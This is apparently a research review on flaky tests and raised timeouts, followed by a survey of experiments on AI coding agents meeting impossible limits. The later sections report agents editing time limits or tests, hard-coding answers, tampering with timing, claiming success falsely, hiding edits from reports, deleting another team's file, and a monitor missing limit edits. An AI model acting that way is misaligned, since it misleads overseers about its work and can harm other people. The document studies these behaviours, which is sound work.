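| 3 | 0 | 600 | 37 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 150 | 10 | 0 |

The units differ between tests. Only the first test visibly depended on its wait. It failed 73% of the time at 225 and never at 413, so some increase may well have been right, although the researchers did not rerun it at the original 300. The other four tests passed every run at every setting. The developers had written that the longer wait was the fix for tests 2, 3 and 5, while the message for test 4 described a reorganization of the code. Lam and colleagues concluded that the longer waits were probably educated guesses unrelated to the failures. Neither they nor the developers could find the real cause in any of the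 four.

This evidence is strongest for tests 2 and 5, which passed even with shorter waits than the ones blamed for their failures. Test 3 originally had no wait, and the shortest the researchers tried was 37, so it may have needed a brief wait, but not one of 600.

A hundred runs can also miss a rare failure. The researchers had separately run 637 known flaky tests 500 times each, and only 119 both passed and failed. In one project, the median failure rate among those tests was 0.6%. A test that fails that rarely has about a 55% chance of passing 100 runs in a row. Some failures may also occur only on a busy machine, where a longer wait could help. The reruns show that developers declared these tests fixed without good evidence that the wait mattered, but they don't show that the tests kept failing.

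An agent could use the same procedure for diagnosis. If it can reproduce a failure, it can vary the wait and see whether the failure rate changes. If the rate stays the same, the wait is probably not the cause. If the rate falls with a longer wait, the agent still needs to find out why the work takes so long.

Of 1,040 tests recorded as fixed at Microsoft, only four needed a second fix, each time because the first was inadequate. One developer explained that the earlier wait had exceeded the relevant idle timeout by only a second, "which was cutting it too fine", and lengthened the wait. The low rate of repeat fixes is weak evidence that the other fixes were right, because the 1,040 include tests that developers had deleted, and the average fix was about three months old. A longer wait that hides a fault would also stop the test from being flaky, so it would count as a successful fix.

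Developers often prefer a wait that is longer than necessary. Pei and colleagues built a tool, TRaf, that looks for wait times in similar lines of a project's tests and in their history, then keeps the first candidate that lets the flaky test pass 100 runs. Of the 16 pull requests they sent with its suggestions, developers accepted three and rejected seven, and six were pending when the paper appeared. Those who rejected the changes generally preferred a longer test run to the risk of renewed flakiness. Developers on one project said they usually just increased the wait, because tests that passed locally often failed in CI. Developers on another said they had no time to work out a better value.

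Like the methods for setting thresholds, TRaf assumes that the program is healthy, so it would also lengthen the wait if the program had become slower.

### Ten times the limit at SAP

Timeouts were an even larger problem for SAP's HANA database. In *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA*, Berndt, Nochta and Bach (2023) sorted a sample of commits meant to fix flaky tests. Raising a test's maximum duration was so common that they added a category for it to Luo and colleagues' scheme.

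In the later study of HANA's timeouts, Berndt and colleagues reran about 700 tests on unchanged code, using machines that were idle at weekends. About 70% of the flaky failures were timeouts. The researchers then multiplied every timeout by ten. After 100 runs of each test, 17% of the tests were flaky, compared with 49% under the original timeouts.

The two figures come from different versions of the database, so other changes to the code may explain part of the drop. The published count for the second version is also wrong. The table lists 95 flaky tests out of 673, or 14%, but its breakdown of flaky tests by failure rate adds up to 119, or nearly 18%. The 95 matches the count for the first group in that breakdown, so it is probably a copying mistake, and the reported 17% is about right.

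Even when tests had ten times as long to finish, 10% of the remaining flaky failures were timeouts. In about half of these, the test ran for more than twice its new limit because the system was too unresponsive to stop it. A longer timeout would not have fixed these failures, which happened to several tests at once on the same machine and led the researchers to suspect broken hardware.

Most of the original limits seem to have been too tight. The researchers used only versions that had passed all of SAP's pre-merge tests, so major defects were unlikely, yet about half of the tests were flaky. Because the versions were chosen to have few faults, the experiment can't show how many faults the longer limits would hide.

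SAP's developers normally made much smaller changes. Berndt and colleagues examined seven years of configuration files and found that developers had adjusted the timeouts of 251 of 1,152 current tests (22%) at least once. Most increases were between 33% and 100%, and the median was 67%. Developers at Mozilla and in the web projects also usually had to guess, and the web developers guessed higher, mostly setting new waits at two to four times the old ones. Small increases can add up, since three increases of 67% multiply a limit by 4.7, and developers had changed some SAP timeouts as many as ten times.

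The paper plots the history of one such test. Its average running time rose steadily until it approached the timeout, and the test became flaky. Developers raised the timeout, and the flakiness fell to zero. The researchers count this as an effective fix. It did fix the flakiness, but the pass rate doesn't show whether the test slowed down because developers had added more checks or because the database had become slower.

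### What a timeout costs

Berndt and colleagues wanted to calculate timeouts instead of guessing them. They measured how much machine time a test used. A short timeout stops slow runs early but triggers more reruns, while a long one does the opposite.

Let *t* be the timeout and *p*(*t*) the probability that a run finishes within it. Let *A*(*t*) be the average running time when the system stops any run that reaches *t*. After a failure, the system reruns the test *m* times, and at SAP *m* is 3. The average cost is then

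*C*(*t*) = *A*(*t*) + *m* × (1 − *p*(*t*)) × *A*(*t*)

The first term is the time for the initial run, and the second is the time for *m* reruns multiplied by the probability that the initial run times out. The researchers applied the formula to a test for which they had more than 500 running times. Its developers had set the timeout to 3 minutes.

| Timeout (minutes) | Average run (minutes) | Runs that finish in time | Calculation | Cost (minutes) |
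|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.55 | 85% | 1.55 + 3 × 0.15 × 1.55 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 1.77 | 96% | 1.77 + 3 × 0.04 × 1.77 | 1.98 |
| 31 | 2.12 | 100% | 2.12 + 0 | 2.12 |

Doubling the timeout to 6 minutes makes the average run longer but prevents most reruns, which lowers the total cost by 12%. A 31-minute timeout would end the false alarms but cost more than the 6-minute one, because a few very slow runs would continue to the end.

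This formula leaves out tests that hang, for instance because two processes are each waiting for the other. A hung test uses the full timeout, and if the cause persists, so does every rerun. If *h* is the probability of a hang, this adds

*h* × *t* × (*m* + 1)

to the cost. With three reruns, a hang costs 12 minutes under the 3-minute limit, 24 under the 6-minute limit and 124 under the 31-minute limit. If 1% of runs hang, the three totals become 2.37, 2.22 and 3.36 minutes. The 6-minute limit is still the cheapest, but the 31-minute limit is now clearly the worst. If more than about 2.2% of runs hang, the original 3-minute limit is the cheapest of the three.

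The researchers found it hard to estimate each test's probability of hanging, so they instead capped the timeout at twice the test's longest recorded running time. That cap is loose for a test with occasional very slow runs. In the example, it would be about 62 minutes, which is too high to affect the answer.

Applied to 709 tests, the method raised the timeout for 385 and lowered it for 272. This eliminated 80% of the flaky timeouts, and the median limit fell from 15 minutes to 11. A single two-hour limit for every test eliminated 99.5% of them. SAP's team chose the two-hour limit as a first step, partly because it was easier to implement and to explain to developers.

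The model has no term for missed faults, unlike the method of Xia and colleagues. If a code change slowed the example test to 5 minutes, the 6-minute limit would hide the slowdown, and the model would count the lack of an error as a saving.

Whether that omission matters depends on what the timeouts are for. SAP introduced them to stop blocked tests from wasting machine time, and a two-hour limit still stops those tests, but later. Anyone at SAP who relied on timeouts to notice slowdowns, however, would need another check.

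### What commit histories leave out

None of these studies can show how often a longer timeout left a fault in place. Commits don't normally record why the test was slow, and a developer who had found the cause might not have raised the timeout.

Fixes to flaky tests give some evidence of how often these tests reveal faults in the program. Among the 161 Apache fixes, 38 changed the program as well as the test. Luo and colleagues report that 94% of those 38, or about 22% of all the fixes, corrected a bug in the program. Schroeder, Phan and Chen (2025), in *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub*, found that 27 of 53 fixes changed the main code, but they don't say how many of those changes corrected a bug that users could have run into. At Microsoft, only about 12% of fixes changed the program.

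Dismissing a flaky failure as a problem with the test is therefore risky. However, these percentages count the cases in which a developer found something to change in the program, not how often faults were masked. If the developer had raised a timeout instead, the data would record the same case as a fix to the test. The risk probably also varies with the type of failure. The Mozilla developers traced 34% of their concurrency failures, in which parallel parts of a program interfere with each other, to the program itself, but none of their failures from inadequate waiting.

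These studies of flaky tests left out some of the cases most relevant to masked faults. Eck and colleagues received 248 classifications and excluded 48. In 24 of these, Mozilla had labeled the failure intermittent but the developer found that it was permanent. In the other 24, the developer never learned the cause and worked around it by rewriting the test and the code. Both exclusions make sense in a study of what causes flakiness, but a study of masked faults should start with those 48. Luo and colleagues kept only the latest fix for each flaky test, which left out earlier fixes that had failed.

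Looking at one commit at a time can also hide a shared cause. Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Flakiness*, studied 810 flaky tests and found that 75% belonged to groups that tended to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests each. If one overloaded service slows a dozen tests, their developers might raise a dozen timeouts, and each change could look sensible on its own. The SAP researchers suspected broken hardware because the failures came from the same machine at the same time, a pattern no single commit would have shown.

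The histories also contain only the failures that developers acted on. In them, 24% of Microsoft's fixes for asynchronous tests lengthened a wait, but that figure doesn't measure how often developers who saw a test time out chose to lengthen the wait, since many would have rerun the test or ignored the failure. Counts of agents' pull requests have the same limitation. An experiment can avoid it by giving every participant the same failure, with a cause that the researchers already know.

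## Experiments that give agents a limit they cannot meet

In 2025, researchers in a project for CS 2881r, a Harvard course on AI safety, gave agents a limit that no legitimate program could meet and let them edit the limit.

### Sorting against the clock

Each agent had to write a Python function that sorts lists of up to 10,000 numbers. The tests checked that the function sorted correctly and finished within `TIME_LIMIT_MS` milliseconds. The agent could edit every file in its workspace, including the test files.

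The experiment has four difficulty levels. At the two easiest, Python's built-in sort is fast enough, so an honest solution takes about one line. At the third, the limit is 0.1 milliseconds, which no honest Python program can meet. The fourth limit is even tighter. It appears to be 0.01 milliseconds, a value that agents mention in their notes.

Some prompts warned that the agent would be shut down and replaced if it failed, some warned that it would lose autonomy and capabilities, and some contained no threat. Half of the prompts told the agent not to modify test files, time limits or evaluation logic. Four levels, three threat conditions and two sets of instructions make 24 combinations. The researchers ran each combination once with each of four models, all released in 2025.

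No agent in this round cheated at the two easier levels. Each model also had 12 runs in which the limit was impossible to meet. GPT-5 mini cheated in all 12, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10 each, and Llama 4 Maverick in 2.

Agents cheated by raising the time limit, preparing answers in advance, interfering with how the test measured time or compared results, or putting off the sorting until after the clock had stopped. Llama cheated only by editing the time limit. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini edited it in some runs and used other methods in others, while GPT-5 mini never edited it. At most 22 of the 34 cheating runs therefore involved loosening the limit.

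These first prompts may have encouraged cheating by urging agents to consider every option and be creative. Gemini cited that encouragement in one run when it tampered with the clock. For a second round, the researchers removed such phrases, made the prompts less dramatic, and added a third set of instructions that prohibited every kind of cheating they had seen so far. This brought the total to 36 runs per model.

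| Model | Cheating, first round (24 runs) | Cheating, second round (36 runs) | First-round cheating that the agent called dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 10 (42%) | 1 (3%) | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 (42%) | 10 (28%) | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12 (50%) | 8 (22%) | 7 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 (8%) | 5 (14%) | 0 of 2 |

Claude Opus 4 almost stopped cheating, so the prompts probably account for much of its first-round figure. Gemini's count stayed at 10, but its rate fell by a third because there were more runs. The new instructions explain part of the drop, since every model except GPT-5 mini cheated least under them. Llama's rate rose, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

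These samples are too small for finer comparisons. In the first round, each model had only four runs with an impossible limit under each threat condition. Three of the models tended to cheat more when the prompt contained a threat, but one or two runs could account for that. Even the overall figure for Llama, 2 of 12 runs with an impossible limit, is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 48%.

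The prohibition did not reliably prevent cheating. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini cheated less in the first round when the prompt included the prohibition, but it made no visible difference to the other two models. All four models cheated at least once despite it. Llama cheated only by raising the limit, so it must have done this at least once after the prompt told it not to change the limit.

### Was the limit a mistake?

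The agents wrote their reasoning in a scratchpad that the prompt described as private, and many admitted there that they were cheating. Claude Opus 4 called one workaround pragmatic, given an impossible requirement and the threat of shutdown. GPT-5 mini sometimes argued that it had prepared the answers in advance without modifying the tests and so had broken no rule, which was true on a literal reading of the first-round instructions.

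Agents that raised the limit often gave a different reason, saying they thought they had found a bug. Llama reasoned that the built-in sort was already highly optimized and another algorithm was unlikely to do much better, so the limit should be more realistic. In a follow-up experiment, Claude Opus 4 suggested that 0.01 might be a mistake for 10 milliseconds or 1.

This is a reasonable argument. Python's built-in sort takes roughly a millisecond on 10,000 random numbers, so a limit of 0.1 milliseconds fails a program that has nothing wrong with it. Timing a trusted version, as in the order-history example, would show the same thing. If someone typed 0.1 instead of 10, raising the limit corrects the typo and doesn't hide a fault in the program.

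But an impossible limit isn't always a typing error. Suppose the sort is part of a control system that must respond within a tenth of a millisecond. The team needs to know that Python is too slow, so it can switch to a faster language or avoid the sort. An agent can find out that the limit can't be met by timing the sort, but only the people who set the limit can say whether they meant it.

Whether the agent did anything wrong therefore depends on its instructions and on what it reports. In half of the first-round runs, the prompt prohibited changing time limits. Raising the limit in those runs broke an instruction even if the agent was right about the typing error, and it could have stopped and explained the problem. In the other half, which had no such rule, an agent that raised the limit to 10 milliseconds, said so and gave its timings would have done roughly what a careful engineer does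 when nobody is available to ask. If it made the same edit and reported only that the tests pass, the team would wrongly believe that the program sorts 10,000 numbers in 0.1 milliseconds.

The failure to report seems the most serious of these, because a wrong guess about a limit does little harm once a reviewer knows about it. However, the experiment doesn't measure whether the agent told the user about the change. The researchers counted any change to the limit as cheating, whatever the instructions, and recorded whether the agent described its own work as dishonest in the scratchpad. Llama scored 0 out of 2 on the second measure, as one would expect from an agent that thought it was correcting an error.

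It is hard to know how sincere such reasoning is. The researchers caution that a scratchpad may not reflect what drives a model's behavior. The agents may also have suspected a test. Claude Opus 4 wrote in 8 of its 24 first-round runs that the scenario might not be real, and it cheated in 5 of those 8.

In the follow-up experiment, Claude Opus 4 had to decide whether it was in a test or in real use. It decided it was in a test in 29 of 36 runs and never cheated in those. In the other 7 runs, which it decided were real use, it cheated once, by raising the limit, which it thought was a mistake. One case is too few to show that this belief affected whether it cheated, because a single edit placed in a run at random would fall among those 7 runs 19% of the time.

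### What a monitor made of the edits

The researchers also tested whether another model could detect the cheating. They gave GPT-5 mini the work of two agents, Claude Opus 4 and another copy of GPT-5 mini, and had it score how suspicious the work looked. In one version it got only the code, and in the other it also got the agent's reasoning.

When the monitor saw only the code, it missed many of Claude Opus 4's cheating runs but did better on GPT-5 mini's. The researchers attribute this to differences in how the agents cheated. GPT-5 mini tended to prepare answers in advance, which leaves suspicious code behind. Claude Opus 4 tended to change the time limit, which the monitor often mistook for a bug fix. In one case, the monitor judged the edit harmless because the original limit was unrealistically strict.

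The researchers count that as a miss, but the monitor had reached the same conclusion as the agents. That conclusion was reasonable from the code alone, because a changed limit looks the same there whether or not someone has prohibited the change.

Showing the monitor the agent's reasoning helped it catch most cases but also produced more false alarms. In one false alarm, an agent considered hard-coding the answers, then submitted an ordinary call to the built-in sort. The monitor gave the agent a high suspicion score because of the idea it had rejected. A reviewer who relies on agents' reasoning would need to compare it with the final edit.

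### Limits that take effort to meet

In the sorting experiment, the honest solution was either trivial or impossible. Most real failures are between these extremes. For example, restoring a missing database index is possible but takes more work than raising a timeout. An agent that never loosens a limit when the real fix is one line might still do so if that fix would take an afternoon.

In one task from *why do models task game*, a set of experiments published in 2026, an agent has to speed up a program that draws charts until it takes less than 150 milliseconds. Earlier work had already cut the time from about 13 seconds to 250 milliseconds, and most models reach the target about one time in three. A script measures the time and compares the output with the previous release, but CI temporarily skips both checks. The prompt also allows the agent to fail honestly by leaving its pull request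 as a draft and undoing its changes.

In one run that the researchers describe in detail, DeepSeek V4 Pro got the time down from 267 to 224 milliseconds without altering the charts. It could reach 143 only by simplifying a calculation, after which 7.7% of the output matched the previous release. It twice undid changes that altered the output, and later discarded all its work and started again. In the end it marked the altered version as ready, arguing that the instructions "don't explicitly say the output must match" and that the difference might count as a feature. It did not mention the altered output in its description of the change.

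This agent left the 150-millisecond limit unchanged but stopped treating the other check as a requirement. In effect, this lowered the required match from 100% to 7.7% without editing a number. The agent had also considered replacing the reference output so that the comparison would pass, but decided against it. The researchers saw an agent knowingly exploit the skipped check in only 2 of 77 runs.

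They also found that how often DeepSeek V4 Pro falsely claimed success depended on what it believed about oversight and about the grader's ability to catch false claims. If the model had honestly misread the task, its claims would not vary in that way. Sometimes it used rough calculations, skewed toward the answer it needed, to conclude that it might have succeeded. An agent's claim that a limit looks like a mistake could be a similar excuse, even though it is sometimes true.

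In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on a wider range of tasks that have honest solutions, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Thaman calls a shortcut that targets the scoring an "exploit". The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Harder versions of the same tasks had more data, tighter time and memory budgets, and more hidden checks. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The increase could be due to chance for the models that started at zero, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in every model. Thaman made the tasks harder in several ways at once, so the results don't show how much the tighter budgets contributed.

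Loosening a limit in the scoring files would fall under Thaman's category of tampering, which covers any change to code or settings that alters what the test measures instead of improving the solution. Across all models and tasks, agents used an exploit in 6.5% of runs, and 19% of exploits were tampering, so agents tampered in about 1.2% of runs. They loosened a limit in those files in at most roughly that share of runs, since tampering also includes rewriting scoring programs and other changes. The 19% figure comes from a chart caption that conflicts with the paper's text about which categories are most common. Thaman also notes that o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero tried to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially on the harder versions, but gives no count.

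In one of Thaman's illustrative traces, an agent has to repair a set of failing tests, and the scoring excludes any run that exceeds its time limit. The agent adds so many retries, with such long pauses, that the run times out and the failures never count. Reconnecting after a failure is normal practice, so the edit could look sensible. Thaman reconstructed the trace from a pattern seen in several runs, so the wording isn't an agent's own.

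Thaman moved the scoring program outside the agent's workspace, protected the files it depends on, removed information that gave away answers and verified intermediate steps. These changes cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and agents completed about as many tasks as before. A team can also put a test's timeout out of the agent's reach, but an agent that maintains a running service may need permission to change the service's limits.

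### Tests that contradict the task

Other experiments make a task impossible by giving it a wrong test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming puzzles and real bugs in Python projects from two established problem sets and changes the tests to contradict the written task. In one puzzle, the correct answer is 2 but the altered test requires 3. The prompt tells the agent to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so an agent that passes has almost certainly cheated.

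Agents cheated much more on the real bugs than on the puzzles. When the researchers changed one expected value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible bug-fixing tasks but only 2.9% of the impossible puzzles. When they added a second test that contradicted the first, GPT-5 passed 54% of the bug-fixing tasks. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods, such as recognizing the test's input and returning the expected answer.

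Zhong and colleagues count all altered tests in one category, so they don't report limit edits separately. Their faulty tests contain wrong answers, not limits that are too strict. They also count an agent as cheating if it corrects the faulty test by changing the 3 back to 2. This raises the same difficulty as the sorting experiment, because the edit repairs a real mistake but the prompt prohibits it.

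The wording of the prompt made a large difference on the puzzles. When told only to write a working function and not to modify the tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the puzzles with contradictory tests. A stricter instruction to stop if they found a flawed test and explain the flaw cut the rates to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the bug-fixing tasks, a similar change only lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. The reason for the smaller effect is unclear, but real software projects resemble the bug-fixing tasks more than the puzzles.

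### Giving agents a way to report the problem

Gomez tested whether a dedicated reporting tool would help more than an instruction. The question was relevant to OpenAI, whose agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 during a security test that included tasks they could not complete. According to Gomez, OpenAI listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the contributing causes.

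The experiment used nine programming problems with known defects in their tests, most of which accept only one of several valid answers. The problems came from a benchmark that Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld introduced in *EvilGenie* (2025). Agents in this benchmark can edit any file, including the test script. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each condition, for 360 runs per condition.

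Some agents had a tool for sending a structured report to a human reviewer. Some had a written policy that prohibited editing the tests or hard-coding answers. Others had both or neither.

Gomez's definition of cheating includes runs with edited tests but a correct solution, so the last column of the table excludes those runs from the count.

| Condition | Runs with cheating, as Gomez counts it | Runs with edited tests | Edited tests, correct solution | Cheating without those runs |
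|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85 (23.6%) | 35 | 30 | 55 (15.3%) |
| Reporting tool | 54 (15.0%) | 22 | 16 | 38 (10.6%) |
| Policy | 35 (9.7%) | 23 | 18 | 17 (4.7%) |
| Both | 19 (5.3%) | 15 | 6 | 13 (3.6%) |

By either count, agents cheated least when they had both the tool and the policy. When agents already had the policy, adding the tool led to 16 fewer cases of cheating by Gomez's definition, but 12 of those were cases where the agent would have edited a defective test and still solved the problem correctly. The other cases fell only from 17 to 13, which could be chance. When combined with the policy, the tool may mainly have made agents report a bad test instead of quietly fixing it.

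These quiet fixes resemble a corrected limit that nobody hears about. Across the four conditions, agents edited the tests in 95 runs. In 70 of them the solution was correct, and in 10 the edit made a wrong solution pass. (The other 15 were wrong solutions that still failed or runs that Gomez could not classify.) Agents mentioned the edit in their submitted answer in only 3 of the 95. In many of the others they had recognized the defect. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, expressed concern about the tests in its reasoning or code comments in 38 of the 39 runs in which it edited them and solved the problem. (That figure includes runs from a fifth condition.)

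This fifth condition added only a short instruction not to reward hack. Agents edited the tests in 44 runs, compared with 35 when they had no instruction, although the total number of cheating runs fell from 85 to 61. The instruction's wording may explain the increase in test edits. It defined reward hacking as passing without a correct, general solution, so an agent that solved the problem and repaired the test had complied. The longer policy explicitly prohibited changes to the tests. A team that wants to hear about every loosened limit should probably tell the agent that, because a general rule against cheating still allows edits that the agent considers correct.

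Agents sent a report in only 16% of runs when they had the reporting tool alone, and in 26% when they also had the policy. They were right about the defect in 153 of the 154 reports.

Gomez's results have several limitations. Gomez used only nine problems, and baseline cheating rates ranged from 2.5% on one to 77.5% on another. The two Gemini models made 85 of the 95 test edits. Gomez also selected models that cheated in at least 8% of baseline runs. With the six models below that threshold included, the baseline rate was about 15% instead of 23.6%. The prompts that introduced the tool also included advice that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so some of the tool's effect may come from that advice.

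Here too, edits to limits can't be separated from other edits. The test script stops each case after six seconds, but Gomez's check detects only that a file changed, so it would count a longer timeout the same as a rewritten answer. None of the nine defects was an overly strict limit. The tool does let agents label a report as a "timeout constraint", so Gomez's design would need little change to study limits.

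### Cheating rates for current models

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) measures how often agents running the latest models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

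These rates cover cheating in general. As Faisal explains, Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. But one example involves a resource limit. An agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared, and it met the limit by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. It then finished without filing a report.

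The overall cheating rate can also be low even when agents cheat often on tasks with an impossible limit. In the first round of the sorting experiment, agents cheated in 34 of 48 runs with an impossible limit (71%) and in none of the 48 with a feasible one. If only one task in 20 had an impossible limit, the same behavior would produce an overall rate of about 3.5%. Gray Swan's figures suggest that the best current models cheat very little on ordinary work, but they don't show what those models do when an honest solution fails.

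Asking an agent whether it loosened a limit may not reveal that it did, so a reviewer should also look for the edit. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

One agent's edit may also influence the next agent's. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, some of which could see their teammates' work. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else do so. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

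The habit carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when they could not see teammates' work, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. A loosened limit could plausibly spread the same way, though Vaid did not study limits. Once a team merges a pull request that raises a timeout, later agents can find it in the project's history, often with a note that it fixed the test.

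## What agents' code changes in real repositories show

No published study appears to count how often agents loosen limits in ordinary work. The nearest evidence comes from studies of the tests in agents' pull requests. The largest of these measured the removal of every check from a test, a more drastic edit than loosening a limit.

### Tests that lost their checks

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compares 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. The researchers used branch names, labels, account names and similar traces to identify 18,375 that agents had contributed to. They treated the other 95,759 as human work, though some probably include agents' work that left no trace.

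This study counts a test as having an explicit check if it contains an assertion, verifies that the program made a certain call, or declares that it expects an exception. A test without one fails only if the code it runs throws an exception. Agent-supported pull requests removed the explicit check from 458 of the 57,858 existing tests they modified (0.79%), compared with 1,658 of 336,752 (0.49%) for human pull requests.

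The agents' share is 1.6 times as high, but Milanese and colleagues don't conclude that agents weaken tests more often. Most pull requests removed no checks and a few removed many, so a handful of projects could account for the gap. A single pull request that removed the checks from 100 tests would make up more than a fifth of the agents' cases.

Their statistical model, which compares the two groups within each project, gives the opposite result. In a typical project, the odds that a modified test lost its check were less than a hundredth as high for agents as for humans. But the model also estimates that agents removed checks more often than humans in 22% of projects. The agents' rate was clearly higher in seven projects and clearly lower in none. The researchers decided that no single figure could summarize this pattern, so they don't claim that agents weaken tests less often either.

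They also didn't inspect the cases by hand, and some may be harmless. The measure ignores checks in helper methods, so moving a test's assertions into a shared helper adds to the count even though the test is as strict as before.

This measure would not detect a loosened limit. If an agent changed `assertEquals(0.5, result, 1e-7)` to `assertEquals(0.5, result, 1e-3)`, the test would still contain an explicit check. The researchers also recorded whether each pull request removed or added assertions, but this edit would count as one removal and one addition, as would a stricter tolerance or a corrected expected value. Java developers can also set a test's timeout in an annotation, and changing it from 30 seconds to 120 would affect none of these counts.

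Agents may have had fewer opportunities than humans to loosen existing limits. Within the same project, and for changes of the same size, agent-supported pull requests added tests more often than human ones but modified existing tests less often. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, a 2026 study, found that 23% of agents' commits touch test files, compared with 13% of other commits. That figure combines new tests with changes to old ones, so it doesn't show whether agents change existing tests more often.

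### Loose limits in new tests

An agent that writes a new test also chooses its limits, and if a limit is loose from the start, the code history won't show anyone loosening it. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported cutting a scheduling function's running time from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. The agent added a test that required the function to finish within 2,000 milliseconds, and a maintainer then suggested 1,000. Either limit might allow a large slowdown, although some margin is sensible because CI machines can be slow and the test may use more data than the agent's measurement did.

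*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) classified the checks in 86,156 changes to test files from agents' pull requests. It counted a check as strong if, for example, it compares a result with a particular value, and as weak if it only confirms that a result exists. By this standard, 80.2% of the changes contained only weak checks or none.

That figure exaggerates how weak the tests are, because the classification covers only the lines a pull request adds. If an agent changes the set-up code in a file full of strong assertions, the change counts as weak. This problem doesn't affect newly created files, where the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The study has no human comparison, and its data end in July 2025. In the newer Java data, 6.4% of the tests agents added had no explicit check, compared with 10.6% of those humans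 added.

A check that counts as strong can still have a loose limit. A test that requires a model's accuracy to exceed 0.85 compares a value, so it would count as strong just as one that requires 0.88 would, even if only the stricter test reliably catches the fault. Banik and colleagues also acknowledge that their categories don't capture detection by timeout. A test meant only to fail when the program hangs may contain no assertion, so it would count as weak whether its timeout was ten seconds or ten hours.

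*Beyond Test Presence* (2026) looked for code patterns associated with flaky tests. It found waits for asynchronous work slightly less often in agents' tests (1.4%) than in humans' (1.9%). These figures don't show how long the waits are or whether anyone lengthened them.

### Configuration files

Many limits, including the time limits on CI jobs, are set in configuration files. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, studied 8,031 pull requests in which agents changed files in YAML, a common configuration format. In the paper's detailed count, 7,817 of agents' 711,923 file changes, or 1.1%, were to CI files, and about 7% of agents' pull requests changed at least one CI file. The paper's summary gives the share of changes to CI files as 3.25%, but that figure covers all YAML files (23,161 changes).

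Ghaleb measures whether projects merged agents' changes and whether the automated runs succeeded, but doesn't record which values agents edited, so the study can't show whether any limit went up or down. Projects merged 67.8% of pull requests that changed CI files and 71.8% of those that didn't. The runs succeeded at almost the same rate, 75.6% and 74.9% respectively. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code.

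Success rates are a poor test of reliability when limits have been loosened, because a job that finishes within a longer time limit counts as a success even if something is wrong with it.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) shows that researchers can classify the direction of configuration changes in large numbers of pull requests. It examined files that describe servers, networks and access rights, and found that 24.1% of agents' extensions to this infrastructure broadened permissions. A broader permission, like a longer timeout, can be necessary or careless, so the figure doesn't show how many of these changes were mistakes.

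### Fixes in the wrong place

Agents also treat symptoms in ways that don't involve a limit. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examines 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs in Python projects. There were 55 bugs that no agent solved, even though 12 of them needed at most ten changed lines in a single file.

For these 12 tasks, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the best agents' attempts with the developers' own fixes. The agents found the right file every time and edited it in 10 cases. They still failed, in 10 of the 12 tasks because they changed the program at the wrong level or misjudged how far the change should reach.

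One of these bugs was in matplotlib, a plotting library that doubles a figure's resolution on some high-density screens. When a user saved a figure, matplotlib stored the doubled value, so each save and reload doubled it again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The developers' three-line fix restored the original value before saving. The best agent found the file and identified the doubling, but it edited four other files to stop the display code from doubling the value.

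The 10 out of 12 isn't a rate for agents' work in general, because Mehtiyev and Assunção chose tasks that every agent had failed. The 12 tasks make up 2.4% of the benchmark, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. One error is fairly forgivable, since the agent seems to have followed a fix suggested in the bug report while the developers chose a redesign. The paper doesn't describe any of the 12 failures as a loosened limit. It mainly shows that an agent can find the relevant code and still fix the wrong thing, so an agent that opened the slow query's file may not have diagnosed the delay.

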